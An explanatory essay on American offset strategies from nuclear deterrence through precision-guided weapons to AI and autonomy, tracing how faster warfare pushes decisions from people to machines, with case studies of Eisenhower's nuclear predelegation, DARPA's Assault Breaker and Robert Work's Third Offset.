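# Offset strategies and the pressure to delegate military decisions to AI

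## What an offset strategy is and what it means to delegate a decision

An offset strategy is a long-term plan to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, with a different strength, usually technology. American officials count three since the Second World War. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to hold off the Soviet Union's larger armies. In the 1970s it turned to guided weapons and the sensors that aim them. Since 2014 the US Department of Defense has sought a similar advantage over China and Russia in artificial intelligence and in uncrewed vehicles and weapons.

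New weapons of this sort also change how quickly someone has to decide to use force, and so who can make that decision.

### Why a state looks for an offset

Large forces take money and people away from everything else a country does. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who led the search for a third offset, traced the American use of offset strategies to the Second World War in an interview with Manea (2018), *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*. Planners calculated that beating Germany and its allies would take more than 200 infantry divisions, each with some 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers. Raising that many would have left too few workers in the factories that supplied the war, so the government stopped at 90 and counted on about 280 groups of combat aircraft to make up the difference. This left little margin, and during the Battle of the Bulge in 1944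 the army ran out of infantry and rushed untrained troops to the front.

Technology can make up for smaller numbers because most unguided shells, bombs and bullets miss. *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes* (Brimley, 2014) explains that commanders therefore gather as many guns and aircraft as they can at the point of attack. A weapon with a one-in-fifty chance of hitting needs fifty shots per hit on average, and a weapon with an even chance needs two. Nuclear weapons get around the problem by destroying everything near the point of impact, and guided weapons do so by correcting their course in flight. With either, a smaller force can hope to beat a larger one that still depends on volume of fire. Harold Brown, defense secretary in the late 1970s, told Congress that superior technology could balance an opponent's strength without matching it "tank-for-tank or soldier-for-soldier" (quoted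 in Martinage, 2014, *Toward a New Offset Strategy*). Opponents respond by copying the technology or finding a way around it, which is why there have been three offsets.

### The First Offset and advance authority to use nuclear weapons

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the Soviet Union had around 175 divisions for a war in Europe and could add another 125 within a month. The United States had 29 active divisions, according to the journalist Peter Grier. It also had 841 nuclear warheads at the end of 1952, against an estimated 120 on the Soviet side. Eisenhower asked how many infantry divisions it would take to deter an invasion of Europe, and by Work's account the answer was again about 90, more than the country would pay for in peacetime. His policy, the New Look, relied instead on the threat of "massive retaliatory damage" (National Security Council, 1953). The council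 listed protecting the American economy among its basic aims, alongside meeting the Soviet threat. Defence spending fell from almost 14 per cent of national output in 1953 to 9.7 per cent in 1956, though the end of the Korean War must account for part of that. Nobody can prove that the policy prevented an invasion, but Work cites as evidence that Soviet planners redesigned their campaign to break through before NATO could bring itself to use nuclear weapons.

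Dependence on nuclear weapons created a problem, because the decision to use them belonged to the president and a surprise attack might cut communications before he gave an order. Eisenhower therefore authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, first for air defence in April 1956, and then in May 1957 against attacks from the sea, against attacks on American forces abroad and in retaliation for a nuclear strike on the United States. James Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, an internal White House analysis of 1958, gives these dates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* passed the authority to the head of Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force. It applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a decision by the president, and it lapsed once someone could reach him again. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated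 Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* dates the instructions to 1959 and reports signs in the files that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept them in force.

Eisenhower was uneasy about how far down the authority should go. In June 1958 he told officials that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", according to the record that Burr (2001) published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. In the same meeting he accepted that the need for a rapid response might require "greater delegation". He tightened the drafts himself, but the final text did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons against a tank invasion.

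Lay found a different weakness in the draft, which allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack came from the Soviet Union, China or their allies. He asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, it might instead belong to a country in the region. Anyone who delegates a decision has to describe in advance when the authority applies, and any mistake in that description is passed on with the authority. Eisenhower's delegates were at least senior officers, who might have noticed that the facts did not fit their instructions.

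### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, deciding to attack, striking it and checking the result. A battle network is the set of linked sensors, command posts and weapons that carry out these steps.

Suppose a column of tanks is driving towards a front line at night. This hypothetical case is modelled on Assault Breaker, an American test programme announced in 1976 that linked airborne radar to guided anti-tank missiles.

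| Step | What happens | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An airborne radar detects about forty vehicles on a road | Which area the radar should search |
| Identify | An analyst compares the radar picture with other intelligence | Whether the vehicles are enemy tanks or something else, such as civilian lorries |
| Decide | A commander receives the location and a report on civilians nearby | Whether to attack, and with which weapon |
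| Strike | A crew launches a missile, which releases smaller guided munitions over the column | Whether to launch. After that, no person picks which munition hits which tank |
| Check | New images of the road arrive | Whether the attack worked, and whether to fire again |

People make decisions at every step, but not all from the same information. The analyst works from radar returns, while the commander works from the analyst's conclusion, "forty enemy tanks", and has little means of checking it. Each decision also takes time. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels five kilometres during ten minutes of deliberation, so a missile aimed at its old position will miss.

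Advocates of speed often cite John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle, called the OODA loop, of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle sooner acts on more recent information, while its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Speed is an advantage only if the faster side's decisions are also sound.

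### Delegation and the classes of weapon

Delegation means giving a machine authority to make a decision within set limits, without a person approving each case. Massie (2016), in *Autonomy and the Future Force*, takes a similar definition from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and compares delegation to ordinary military command. A superior tells a competent subordinate what to achieve and where the limits are, and the subordinate asks for guidance when a limit is reached. The comparison is imperfect because a machine stops only at limits that its designers thought to specify and its sensors can detect, whereas a good lieutenant may also stop because something looks wrong.

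Massie, a Royal Air Force officer, argues that willingness to delegate should depend on how predictable the surroundings are. An airline autopilot needs little supervision because its surroundings are predictable. Near an enemy, who has strong reason to make the surroundings unpredictable, people should place little trust in the machine and keep close control of it. If Massie is right, fighting between capable opponents creates the strongest demand for fast machine decisions in many of the places where there is least reason to trust them.

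American policy sorts weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive in 2026. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target, and the missile then homes in on it without further help. The strike on the tank column would probably also qualify, because the directive's examples of a target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank, regardless of location, does not count as a group.

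A semi-autonomous weapon may still do much of the work before the human choice, such as pointing out potential targets to the operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software on each drone identified and prioritised targets, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Humans made the formal decision, but software had helped arrange the options. The same article describes a case that the definition does not settle. A swarm of drones sets out for a tank formation that a scout aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether any person selected those targets.

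An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Massie gives the example of a Patriot air-defence battery in a major war, which might scan a zone cleared of friendly aircraft, use fixed rules to identify threats, and fire on its own. If a crew can halt it, the battery is operator-supervised. The crew formally has the final decision, but relies largely on the battery's classification of what is in the sky. If the display marks a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew has only seconds to find a reason to doubt it, and the battery fires if they do nothing.

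An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense includes operator-supervised weapons in this category. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters and arguably meets the definition. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, as able to choose and attack targets without an operator. People set the place, the time and the type of target for such a weapon, but the machine decides which individual targets to attack. In the invented case, a commander would release the weapon against any tank in a certain valley for the next two hours, possibly before the column had arrived.

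Public debate mostly uses different terms for the same distinctions. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only what a person has selected, "on the loop" when the weapon acts by itself but a person can intervene, and "out of the loop" when the weapon acts by itself and no one can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous classes. The phrases are convenient but slightly misleading, since the person "in the loop" of a fire-and-forget missile plays no further part after launch.

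A weapon's class also depends as much on what it is permitted to do as on its engineering. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole attack by itself, and has advertised it with an operator "on the loop". Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator makes the final call on every engagement. Just Security points out that this would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. New settings and orders could move such a weapon into another class without new hardware, so a commander short of time or staff would already have that option.

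### Software that only advises

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person. Massie imagines one that follows every air mission and damage report and offers the air commander alternative plans for the next day. The commander is free to choose among them but never sees the plans the software has discarded. In the case of the tank column, such a system might label the forty vehicles as tanks and put them at the top of a list of sixty possible targets. The analyst and the commander would both still approve the strike, but they would be ruling on a recommendation instead of forming their own judgement, as they had to before.

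This kind of influence is easy to miss because official definitions cover weapons. The Department of Defense directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may cover the missile but does not cover the software that proposed the target. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans operations would fit, and notes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires.

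### From better weapons to machine decisions

An offset strategy does not require a state to let machines make decisions. Britain's air defences of 1940 had radar, telephones and underground command posts, and Work calls them the first modern battle network. They allowed an outnumbered air force to hold off the Luftwaffe, and people made the decisions at every stage, from plotting a raid to firing the guns. People could keep up because the bombers were slow enough and came in few enough groups. Missiles leave much less time, and a force with thousands of uncrewed systems may face more decisions than its people can make.

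Work told Manea that the Pentagon meant to keep humans in or on the loop in most instances, but to delegate decisions to machines in some areas, such as cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence. Does relying on quality over numbers keep adding to the areas where machines decide, and can humans maintain oversight if it does?

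## The Second Offset: accuracy and fast targeting in place of numbers

By the mid-1970s the threat to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons had become much less credible, because the Soviet Union could respond in kind. Grant (2016) dates the Soviet lead in warheads to 1978, when the Soviet Union had 25,393 and the United States had 24,243. Brimley quotes William Perry, who directed research and engineering at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, recalling that the Soviet Union had nuclear parity and "about a 3-fold advantage in conventional weapons". Perry gives the same ratio for the tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Europe, in a speech published by Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997).

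NATO was unlikely to close the gap with more troops. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *New Technology for NATO* (1987) that the alliance would add many divisions, for economic and political reasons. Perry later said that relying on better technology had been "no great leap of brilliance" but a necessity.

### How much better a smaller force has to be

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off in a simple model of battle. Let A and B be the numbers of weapons that the two sides still have. Let a be the number of B's weapons that each of A's weapons destroys per hour, and b the same rate for B's weapons. If everyone can see and aim at the enemy, the losses are

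dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Each side loses weapons at a rate that depends on how many enemy weapons are firing at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²),

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. The sides are equal, in the sense that they wipe each other out at the same moment, when aA₀² = bB₀². This is the square law. Numbers count twice because the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

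Suppose NATO has 100 tanks and the Warsaw Pact has 300. To fight to a draw, NATO needs tanks nine times as effective as the Pact's. If they are only three times as effective, the Pact destroys all 100 and still has about 245 of its own (√(300² − 3 × 100²) ≈ 245).

A smaller force needs less of an advantage per weapon when gunners cannot see individual targets and fire into an area. A shell is then more likely to hit something if the area holds more targets, so each side's losses depend on the size of both forces: dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB. The sides are equal when aA₀ = bB₀, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness per weapon. This linear law also describes a series of one-on-one duels.

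Real battles differ from both models. The equations assume that effectiveness stays constant, that every weapon is in range from the start and that nobody retreats, surrenders or receives reinforcements. They also leave out terrain and surprise. Perry's ratio compared total equipment, but an attacker can choose where to concentrate its forces. By one estimate in War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* (2014), a single NATO battalion at the front might have faced 120 tanks within half an hour.

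The assumption about reinforcements gave American planners an opening. Soviet doctrine sent forces forward in successive waves, or echelons, with later waves meant to advance through any gap the first had made. If the 300 tanks arrive in three waves of 100, and the defenders defeat each wave before the next arrives, then under the square law the defenders need to be only three times as effective, because 100² + 100² + 100² is three times 100². If missiles destroy half of the second and third waves on the road, they need to be only 1.5 times as effective. Keeping the waves apart and reducing their numbers could therefore help the defenders as much as a far better tank.

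Accuracy alone could in principle provide a ninefold gain. The improvement described earlier, from one hit in fifty shots to one in two, makes each shot 25 times as effective. But if sensors and staff can supply a launcher with targets for only a fifth of the time that an unguided gun would spend firing, the gain shrinks to fivefold. A force that meant to replace numbers with accuracy therefore also had to find targets and pass them on quickly.

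### Brown and Perry's strategy

Harold Brown and Perry built on work already under way. Laser-guided bombs had brought down the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam in 1972, after 871 unsuccessful attacks. In 1973 the Pentagon's advanced research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a long-range study of ways to respond to a Warsaw Pact attack. Grant follows Robert Work in treating that study as the strategy's true beginning.

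The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 made the problem look more urgent. The two sides lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe, according to War on the Rocks, and cheap anti-tank missiles that a soldier could carry proved able to stop tanks. *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth* (Tomes, 2015) reports that Israel lost 100 aircraft in the first 18 days, many to Soviet-made missiles. NATO counted on aircraft to blunt an attack by Soviet armoured divisions, which would advance under the same kind of air defences.

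Perry's answer was what he called a "reconnaissance strike force", built around guided weapons. A reconnaissance system would find the targets, and stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect, would carry some of the weapons past the air defences. He told Congress in 1978 that the aim was to see every valuable target on the battlefield, hit anything the force could see and destroy anything it could hit. Critics at the time argued that the equipment would fail in the confusion of battle and was too complicated for ordinary soldiers to run and maintain.

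### How Assault Breaker was meant to work

DARPA tried to join these pieces together in a programme called Assault Breaker. The Defense Science Board recommended a trial of the idea in 1976, but DARPA did not agree to fund a full programme until May 1978, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history the agency commissioned.

The idea came from air defence. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar specialist at DARPA, suggested using a radar that detects moving vehicles to steer a missile towards a group of tanks, much as air defenders steer a missile towards an aircraft. Tracking, targeting and guidance already had to work as one process in air defence, where the Patriot and Aegis accidents later happened. Without something similar on land, NATO would have to wait until the tanks came into view, and by then a company could be facing a whole battalion.

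GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, divides the sequence into eleven steps. First, an aircraft flies well behind NATO's front line and scans a chosen area on the other side. Its radar, Pave Mover, alternates between imaging the ground and detecting movement on it. The radar sends its data to a ground station, where computers process them and staff look for targets worth attacking. The battlefield commander then decides whether to attack.

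After that decision, the radar kept following the column while a launcher fired one or more missiles. Each missile first steered by its own instruments. As it neared the column, the radar measured the positions of both and sent the missile corrections, and at the right point the missile released its submunitions. DARPA tested two types of missile, the T-16 and the T-22, with ranges of about 100 and 120 kilometres and room for 20 submunitions each, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

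The submunitions found and hit tanks without help. One kind, made by General Dynamics, fell to a few hundred metres and then glided forward while its sensor swept from side to side for heat sources such as a tank's engine. When something matched the pattern of a tank, the weapon steered into it. A simpler kind, the Skeet, fired a metal slug down at a tank from about 100 metres. Weapons like the Skeet cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as the gliders, but the gliders could search an area some 50 times larger.

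DARPA ran a separate project, BETA, to automate some of the analysts' work. Its software compared reports from radars, radio intercepts and other sensors to find ones that seemed to describe the same target. DARPA meant to connect BETA to Assault Breaker, but the two projects' schedules never matched.

Robert Fossum, the director who approved Assault Breaker, thought it "fragile" because it depended on so many links untested in combat. If each of GAO's eleven steps worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only 57 per cent of the time.

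### Why the age of the data mattered

The missile's own instruments were accurate enough to guide it to a fixed target such as a bridge. Against a moving column, the possible error is roughly the column's speed multiplied by the time between the last observation of its position and impact. That includes the time needed to send and process the data, decide, prepare the launcher and fly to the target.

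A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about eight metres every second. The gliding submunition searched a strip between 500 and 1,000 metres wide, so vehicles driving from the centre straight towards the edge would leave even the widest strip within a minute. A missile averaging a kilometre a second needs 100 seconds to fly 100 kilometres, so it would arrive too late even if there were no delay before launch.

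The engineers therefore worked backwards from the submunition. The area it could search determined the "basket", the place and moment at which the missile had to release its load, and the basket determined how accurate the guidance had to be. Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman (1991) describe this reasoning in an earlier history of the programme, *DARPA Technical Accomplishments*.

Corrections in flight made the age of the first report less important. If the missile receives a fresh position ten seconds before it releases the submunitions, the column moves only about 80 metres before the release. The commander's decision time no longer adds directly to the error, provided that the radar has held the track. Even so, the 1991 history by Van Atta and colleagues says that the decision had to be rapid when the target was mobile. A column can drive into a wood or a town while a staff discusses it, and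 the radar may lose it there. Without corrections in flight, every second of deliberation adds directly to the aiming error, which is one way human decision time becomes a bottleneck.

### Which decisions passed to machines

Assault Breaker gave machines the tasks that people could not do fast enough or were too far away to do. The radar and its computers had to track many vehicles continuously while guiding several missiles to separate places. The data links had to send positions to a missile in flight faster than a person could read them out. In the final seconds, only the submunition was close enough to distinguish individual tanks.

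People still chose the area to search and the group of vehicles to attack. Nobody in the programme seems to have proposed taking those choices away from the commander. The pressure to delegate arose because targets moved, and it applied mainly to the steps after the commander's decision.

GAO reported, however, that the test version of Pave Mover could not distinguish armoured vehicles from lower-value targets, and that an Army and Air Force working group had warned in June 1980 that this gap could endanger the whole concept. A commander relying on the radar alone would have approved an attack on a group of moving vehicles without knowing which were tanks, and a heat sensor would then have determined which to treat as tanks. Other intelligence might have filled the gap, which is one reason the missing connection to BETA mattered. In this design a person selected the target group, as the current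 American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, but the weapon did part of the identification after launch.

### What the tests established

DARPA tested the components before the complete system. In the 1979 budget year, tests of submunitions attached to aircraft and towers showed that they could detect targets and home in on them. In free-fall trials in 1980, submunitions that used a short-wavelength radar instead of a heat sensor failed, and DARPA abandoned them late that year.

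The T-16 missile flew ten times and the T-22 four times in 1981 and 1982. Both reached the required accuracy, but according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, relatively few of the flights went without problems. In the last series, at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982, several attempts failed, but in the final one five General Dynamics submunitions each hit a different tank. The Skeets hit nothing in this series.

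Both histories by Van Atta and colleagues date this success to late 1982, but War on the Rocks puts a successful demonstration in late 1981. The histories are more detailed and draw partly on interviews with the people involved, so their date is probably more accurate.

Five hits out of five is impressive for the submunition but proves less about the whole system. A radar on the ground took the place of the airborne one. In their 2003 history, Van Atta and colleagues also doubt that any of the trials fully reproduced wartime use of the submunitions, partly because aircraft had dropped them instead of a missile. And because the tanks were standing still, the trials never tested whether the system could hit tanks that had moved since the decision to attack, the ability that justified its complexity.

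The human part of the sequence received even less attention. In February 1981 GAO wrote that the arrangements for command, control and communications remained undefined and that the demonstration would simulate them. The trials of radar and missiles could therefore give little idea of how long a commander would take to decide, or how often the decision would be right.

### What the services bought

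The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system. Its parts went separate ways, and the part that hunted moving tanks took longest.

| Part | Result in the trials | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne radar | Two competing designs located and tracked vehicles and could guide a missile | The JSTARS aircraft, used in the 1991 Gulf War while still in development |
| Ballistic missile | Both types were accurate enough | The Army's ATACMS missile, first used in 1991, with bomblets for unarmoured targets |
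| Gliding submunition | Five hits on five stationary tanks | A successor, BAT, reached the Army in small numbers in 2002. The missile version that carried it ended in 2003 |
| Skeet | No hits in the last series | The Air Force's Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which aircraft drop |
| BETA data fusion | Worked in separate trials | A version stayed in Europe and supported operations in Bosnia |

DARPA's own summary, *Assault Breaker*, credits the programme with the foundations of several weapons that the services fielded "with high success". That is fair for the radar aircraft and the missile. DARPA also traces the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, in service from 1994, to the Skeet. But as late as 2003, more than twenty years after the trials, JSTARS could not send a new target position to a missile in flight, so the connection between radar and missile that was the purpose of Assault Breaker still did not exist.

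Technical problems explain part of the delay. Engineers still had to shrink the sensors to fit inside a missile, and the radar software proved larger and more complex than expected. The armed services' interests mattered at least as much. The Army would have depended on an Air Force radar that might be busy elsewhere when the Army needed it. Long-range missiles also competed for money with the tanks and fighter aircraft that the two services preferred, and a senior Army general told a DARPA manager in 1978 that "the Army doesn't like missiles". An attempt to develop a common missile broke down in 1984, when the Air Force chose a cruise missile and withdrew its staff from the joint office. Despite the technical case for faster targeting, the two services were unwilling to give up control of their own parts of the sequence.

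NATO did adopt the underlying idea in November 1984 as Follow-On Forces Attack, a plan to strike the later Soviet waves while they were still one to three days from the front. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO On the Upbeat* describes how, if the plan worked, the second and third waves would be stuck and the Warsaw Pact, rather than NATO, would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some European governments worried that the plan would take resources away from the front. West Germany objected to ballistic missiles in particular, fearing that a strike deep into Soviet rear areas could start a nuclear war on German soil.

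### The Soviet reading

Soviet officers took the programme seriously before it had produced a working weapon. They called a battle network armed with guided weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex", and their theorists considered it a "military-technical revolution". The Soviet invasion plan relied on massed armour arriving in waves. If an opponent could see and hit those waves on the road, massing would mainly give it more targets.

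Work told Manea how this view developed. In 1979 a large Soviet war game examined what would happen if NATO could strike the later waves with long-range guided weapons. The results suggested that NATO would break up the attack before any breakthrough, without using nuclear weapons, if the network performed as the Americans expected. After the American trials, the Soviets concluded that this result was correct. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, said that guided conventional weapons could have roughly the same effect on a battlefield as tactical nuclear ones.

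If this account is right, the strategy achieved its purpose without a war. But the account is second-hand, and comes from an official who was arguing for another offset strategy. The Soviet conclusion was also conditional on the network working as advertised, and by 1984 nobody had seen the complete network hit a moving tank. The strategy could still deter, because deterrence depends on what the opponent expects, and Soviet planners may have overestimated the American system. Their fear is therefore good evidence that the strategy deterred them, but it tells us little about whether the system would have worked in battle.

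The timing of the Soviet reaction is also uncertain. In his 2014 article in War on the Rocks, Robert Tomes writes that Ogarkov recommended a pause in Soviet arms purchases after learning of Assault Breaker. In his 2015 article, Tomes places a recommendation to stop buying new equipment at the end of the Cold War and connects it with the weapons used in the Gulf. Both may have happened, but the first would show a reaction to Assault Breaker and the second a reaction to the weapons used in the Gulf. Tomes also points out that the United States never tested the strategy against the enemy it was designed for, and that a successful deterrent leaves little to measure.

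Work and Grant go further and credit the strategy with helping to end the Cold War, but Perry was more careful. Manea quotes him describing containment, deterrence and the offset strategy as parts of a "holding strategy" that kept the peace until the Soviet system failed for internal reasons.

### The Gulf War as a test

The United States first used the new equipment on a large scale in early 1991, in the war against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. Most of Iraq's weapons were Soviet-made, so the American-led coalition faced much of the equipment that Perry's programmes were meant to defeat. The coalition won quickly and with few losses.

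The best evidence for the idea behind Assault Breaker comes from the fighting around the Saudi town of Khafji. Two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, flew 49 missions in the Gulf. During the battle, one detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to reinforce the attack, and other aircraft stopped the column before it arrived. Planners in the 1970s had imagined attacking follow-on forces in much this way. Later, JSTARS tracked the Iraqi retreat from Kuwait City and sent the information to the air operations centre, where commanders directed aircraft against the columns.

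The targeting at Khafji was also less automatic than in Assault Breaker. The radar found the vehicles, but people read the display and sent the aircraft. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles during the war, at air-defence sites, supply and artillery positions and bridges, which were mostly stationary targets. The war showed how much a shared, current picture of the battlefield could help human commanders, but it did not test a missile that receives corrections in flight and releases weapons that select which tanks to attack.

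Even then, people disagreed about how much guided weapons had contributed to the victory. According to Perry, who was hostile to its argument, a later GAO report claimed that unguided bombs had mattered more because the coalition dropped many more of them and each one cost less. Perry replied that the proper measure was the number of targets destroyed, and that guided weapons also put fewer aircrews and civilians in danger. His measure is better for judging an offset strategy, because the purpose of such a strategy is to get more effect from fewer weapons.

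A more serious objection is that Iraq was too weak an opponent to be a good test of the strategy. Perry himself said that the two sides had essentially equal numbers, so the war could not directly show that quality overcomes a threefold disadvantage. Lanchester's square law offers a partial reply. Under that law, a side that destroys an equally large opponent while losing only 1 per cent of its own weapons must be about 50 times as effective, far more than the ninefold advantage that NATO needed.

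The figure is hard to apply to Europe because effectiveness in the equations depends on the enemy's training and morale, the terrain and who controls the air, as well as on the weapon. In the Gulf the coalition had months to prepare, fought over open desert and won control of the air early. In Europe the radar would have had to work in worse weather and over more cluttered ground, and the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to jam it and attack the aircraft that carried it. When JSTARS flew over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996, by one account it coped with bad weather and rough terrain, but the Pentagon's testing office found that it broke down too often and fell short of the required time on station.

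*Military Innovation and the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004) describes how belief in an American-led revolution in warfare had spread through the Pentagon by the mid-1990s. It cites the scholar Stephen Biddle's complaint that the idea became a candidate for government policy faster than researchers could examine the evidence for it.

Work told Manea that the ease of the victory alarmed Russia and China, and that both set out to match American guided weapons and the networks that direct them. Lanchester's equations show why such a match would worry a country that relies on quality. Once both sides have equally accurate weapons, a equals b, and a force outnumbered three to one again lacks the ninefold advantage it needs.

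## The Third Offset: teams of humans and machines

By 2014 the Pentagon's leaders believed that Russia and China had largely caught up. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015) warned of opponents who could match the range, accuracy and density of American guided-missile salvoes. Work dated the end of American dominance to the months between December 2013, when China began reclaiming land in the South China Sea, and March 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary, announced the search for a third offset in November 2014, and Work, his deputy, led it.

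The fighting in eastern Ukraine gave the Americans an idea of what such an opponent could do. Ukrainian commanders told them that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of using the radio. Russian jamming made Ukrainian drones drop out of the sky and turned artillery shells into duds. It is harder to say how far Russia and China had caught up overall. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes the growth in their abilities as American planners perceived it and does not check it against intelligence assessments.

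Distance mattered more than it had in the 1970s, when American divisions were already in Germany. To fight China, American forces would have to cross an ocean, get past long-range missiles and then face an opponent with equally modern weapons, all under cyberattack and jamming. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) adds that China has more guided missiles in the region and nearly a continent to hide them in.

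Work's advisers on the Defense Science Board told him that the United States had to win the competition in artificial intelligence and autonomy. They admitted they could not prove the technology had reached a turning point. Work did not expect a long lead, because companies were developing most of the technology and rivals could buy it too. He planned to begin with war games, experiments and demonstrations, which would cost roughly $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget.

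### Work's five components

Work's central idea was to combine people and machines in one battle network. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* quotes him distinguishing two ways to do this. In "collaboration" a computer helps a person make a better decision, and in "combat teaming" crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together. His full list had five components. He did not say who would decide what in each, but his examples imply roughly the following division.

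| Component | Example | What the machine decides | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Israel's Iron Dome, which works out where incoming rockets will land | Which rockets to ignore and which to intercept | When to switch the system on and what it should protect |
| Human-machine collaboration | The F-35 fighter's helmet, which combines data from all round the aircraft | What the pilot sees and how prominently | Where to fly and what to attack |
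| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics, and automation that allows a smaller cockpit crew | When to give a warning or take over a routine task | How to respond |
| Crewed and uncrewed combat teams | One commander directing a swarm of drones | How the drones move and share out the work | The task and its limits |
| Network-enabled autonomous weapons | Bombs that can find their way without satellite navigation | The route, and in some designs which target to hit | The target, or a list of acceptable targets |

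The components were meant to operate together. Work described seven missiles flying towards a group of warships. One climbs to observe how the ships defend themselves and detects something that is not in its library. It sends this information to a learning machine, which recommends a response. The mission commander then changes the plan and the software of the next seven missiles before they launch.

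A person approves the change in this example, but has little opportunity to check it. The commander did not see the ships' defences and probably cannot read the software. The recommendation may still be good, and if the next salvo is due in five minutes there may be no better source of advice.

Work was also inconsistent about the fifth component. When he described it in detail in December 2015, he spoke of "semi-autonomous" weapons, but in his summary a few moments later he called them "autonomous". The Pentagon distinguishes the two by whether a person has selected the target, and officials were trying to reassure the public on that point.

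### The promise and its exceptions

In the same speech Work said that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force", and immediately added that a force under attack at machine speed would want a machine to protect it. He was more emphatic in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in April 2016, where he said people would remain "the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period. End of story." He then raised the case of 60 incoming missiles, which no person could sort out in time, and concluded, "The human will make the decision, but the machine protects."

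The speed of a missile attack supports the exception. A missile flying just above the sea at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so if a ship's radar first detects it at 30 kilometres, the crew has about 30 seconds to respond. If sixty missiles arrive together, the crew has half a second for each, even before subtracting the time an interceptor needs to reach its target. The human decision in Work's sentence can therefore only be the earlier decision to switch the system to automatic.

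He said as much in December 2016, in a public discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system had had an automatic option since 1986, he said, and in a mass attack "you hit the I believe button". He could conceive of delegating authority only "in those cases where machine speed is critical", and named cyberattack, electronic warfare and missile defence. He had used a similar test, human reaction time, earlier that year, as Pellerin (2016) reported in *Work*.

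This is a reasonable limit for missile defence. The target has nobody aboard and is already attacking, and the alternative may be to lose the ship. The danger is that the system mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for a missile. Software that blocks a cyberattack may shut down the wrong network, but that does not usually kill anyone directly.

However, the test depends on the speed of the fighting, which changes with the weapons on both sides. Work expected hypersonic missiles and weapons that strike at the speed of light. Each would leave less time to decide, so more decisions would meet his test without any change in policy.

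American strategy also worked in this direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports Work's assurance that the aim was to enhance and speed up human control of forces, not to replace it. But Work's later book chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, describes a plan to put narrow autonomous systems, under human supervision, into every part of the battle network so that it could operate faster than any opponent's. If the plan succeeded, the opponent would have less time to respond and a reason to automate as well, and the United States would have helped to widen the exception for machine speed.

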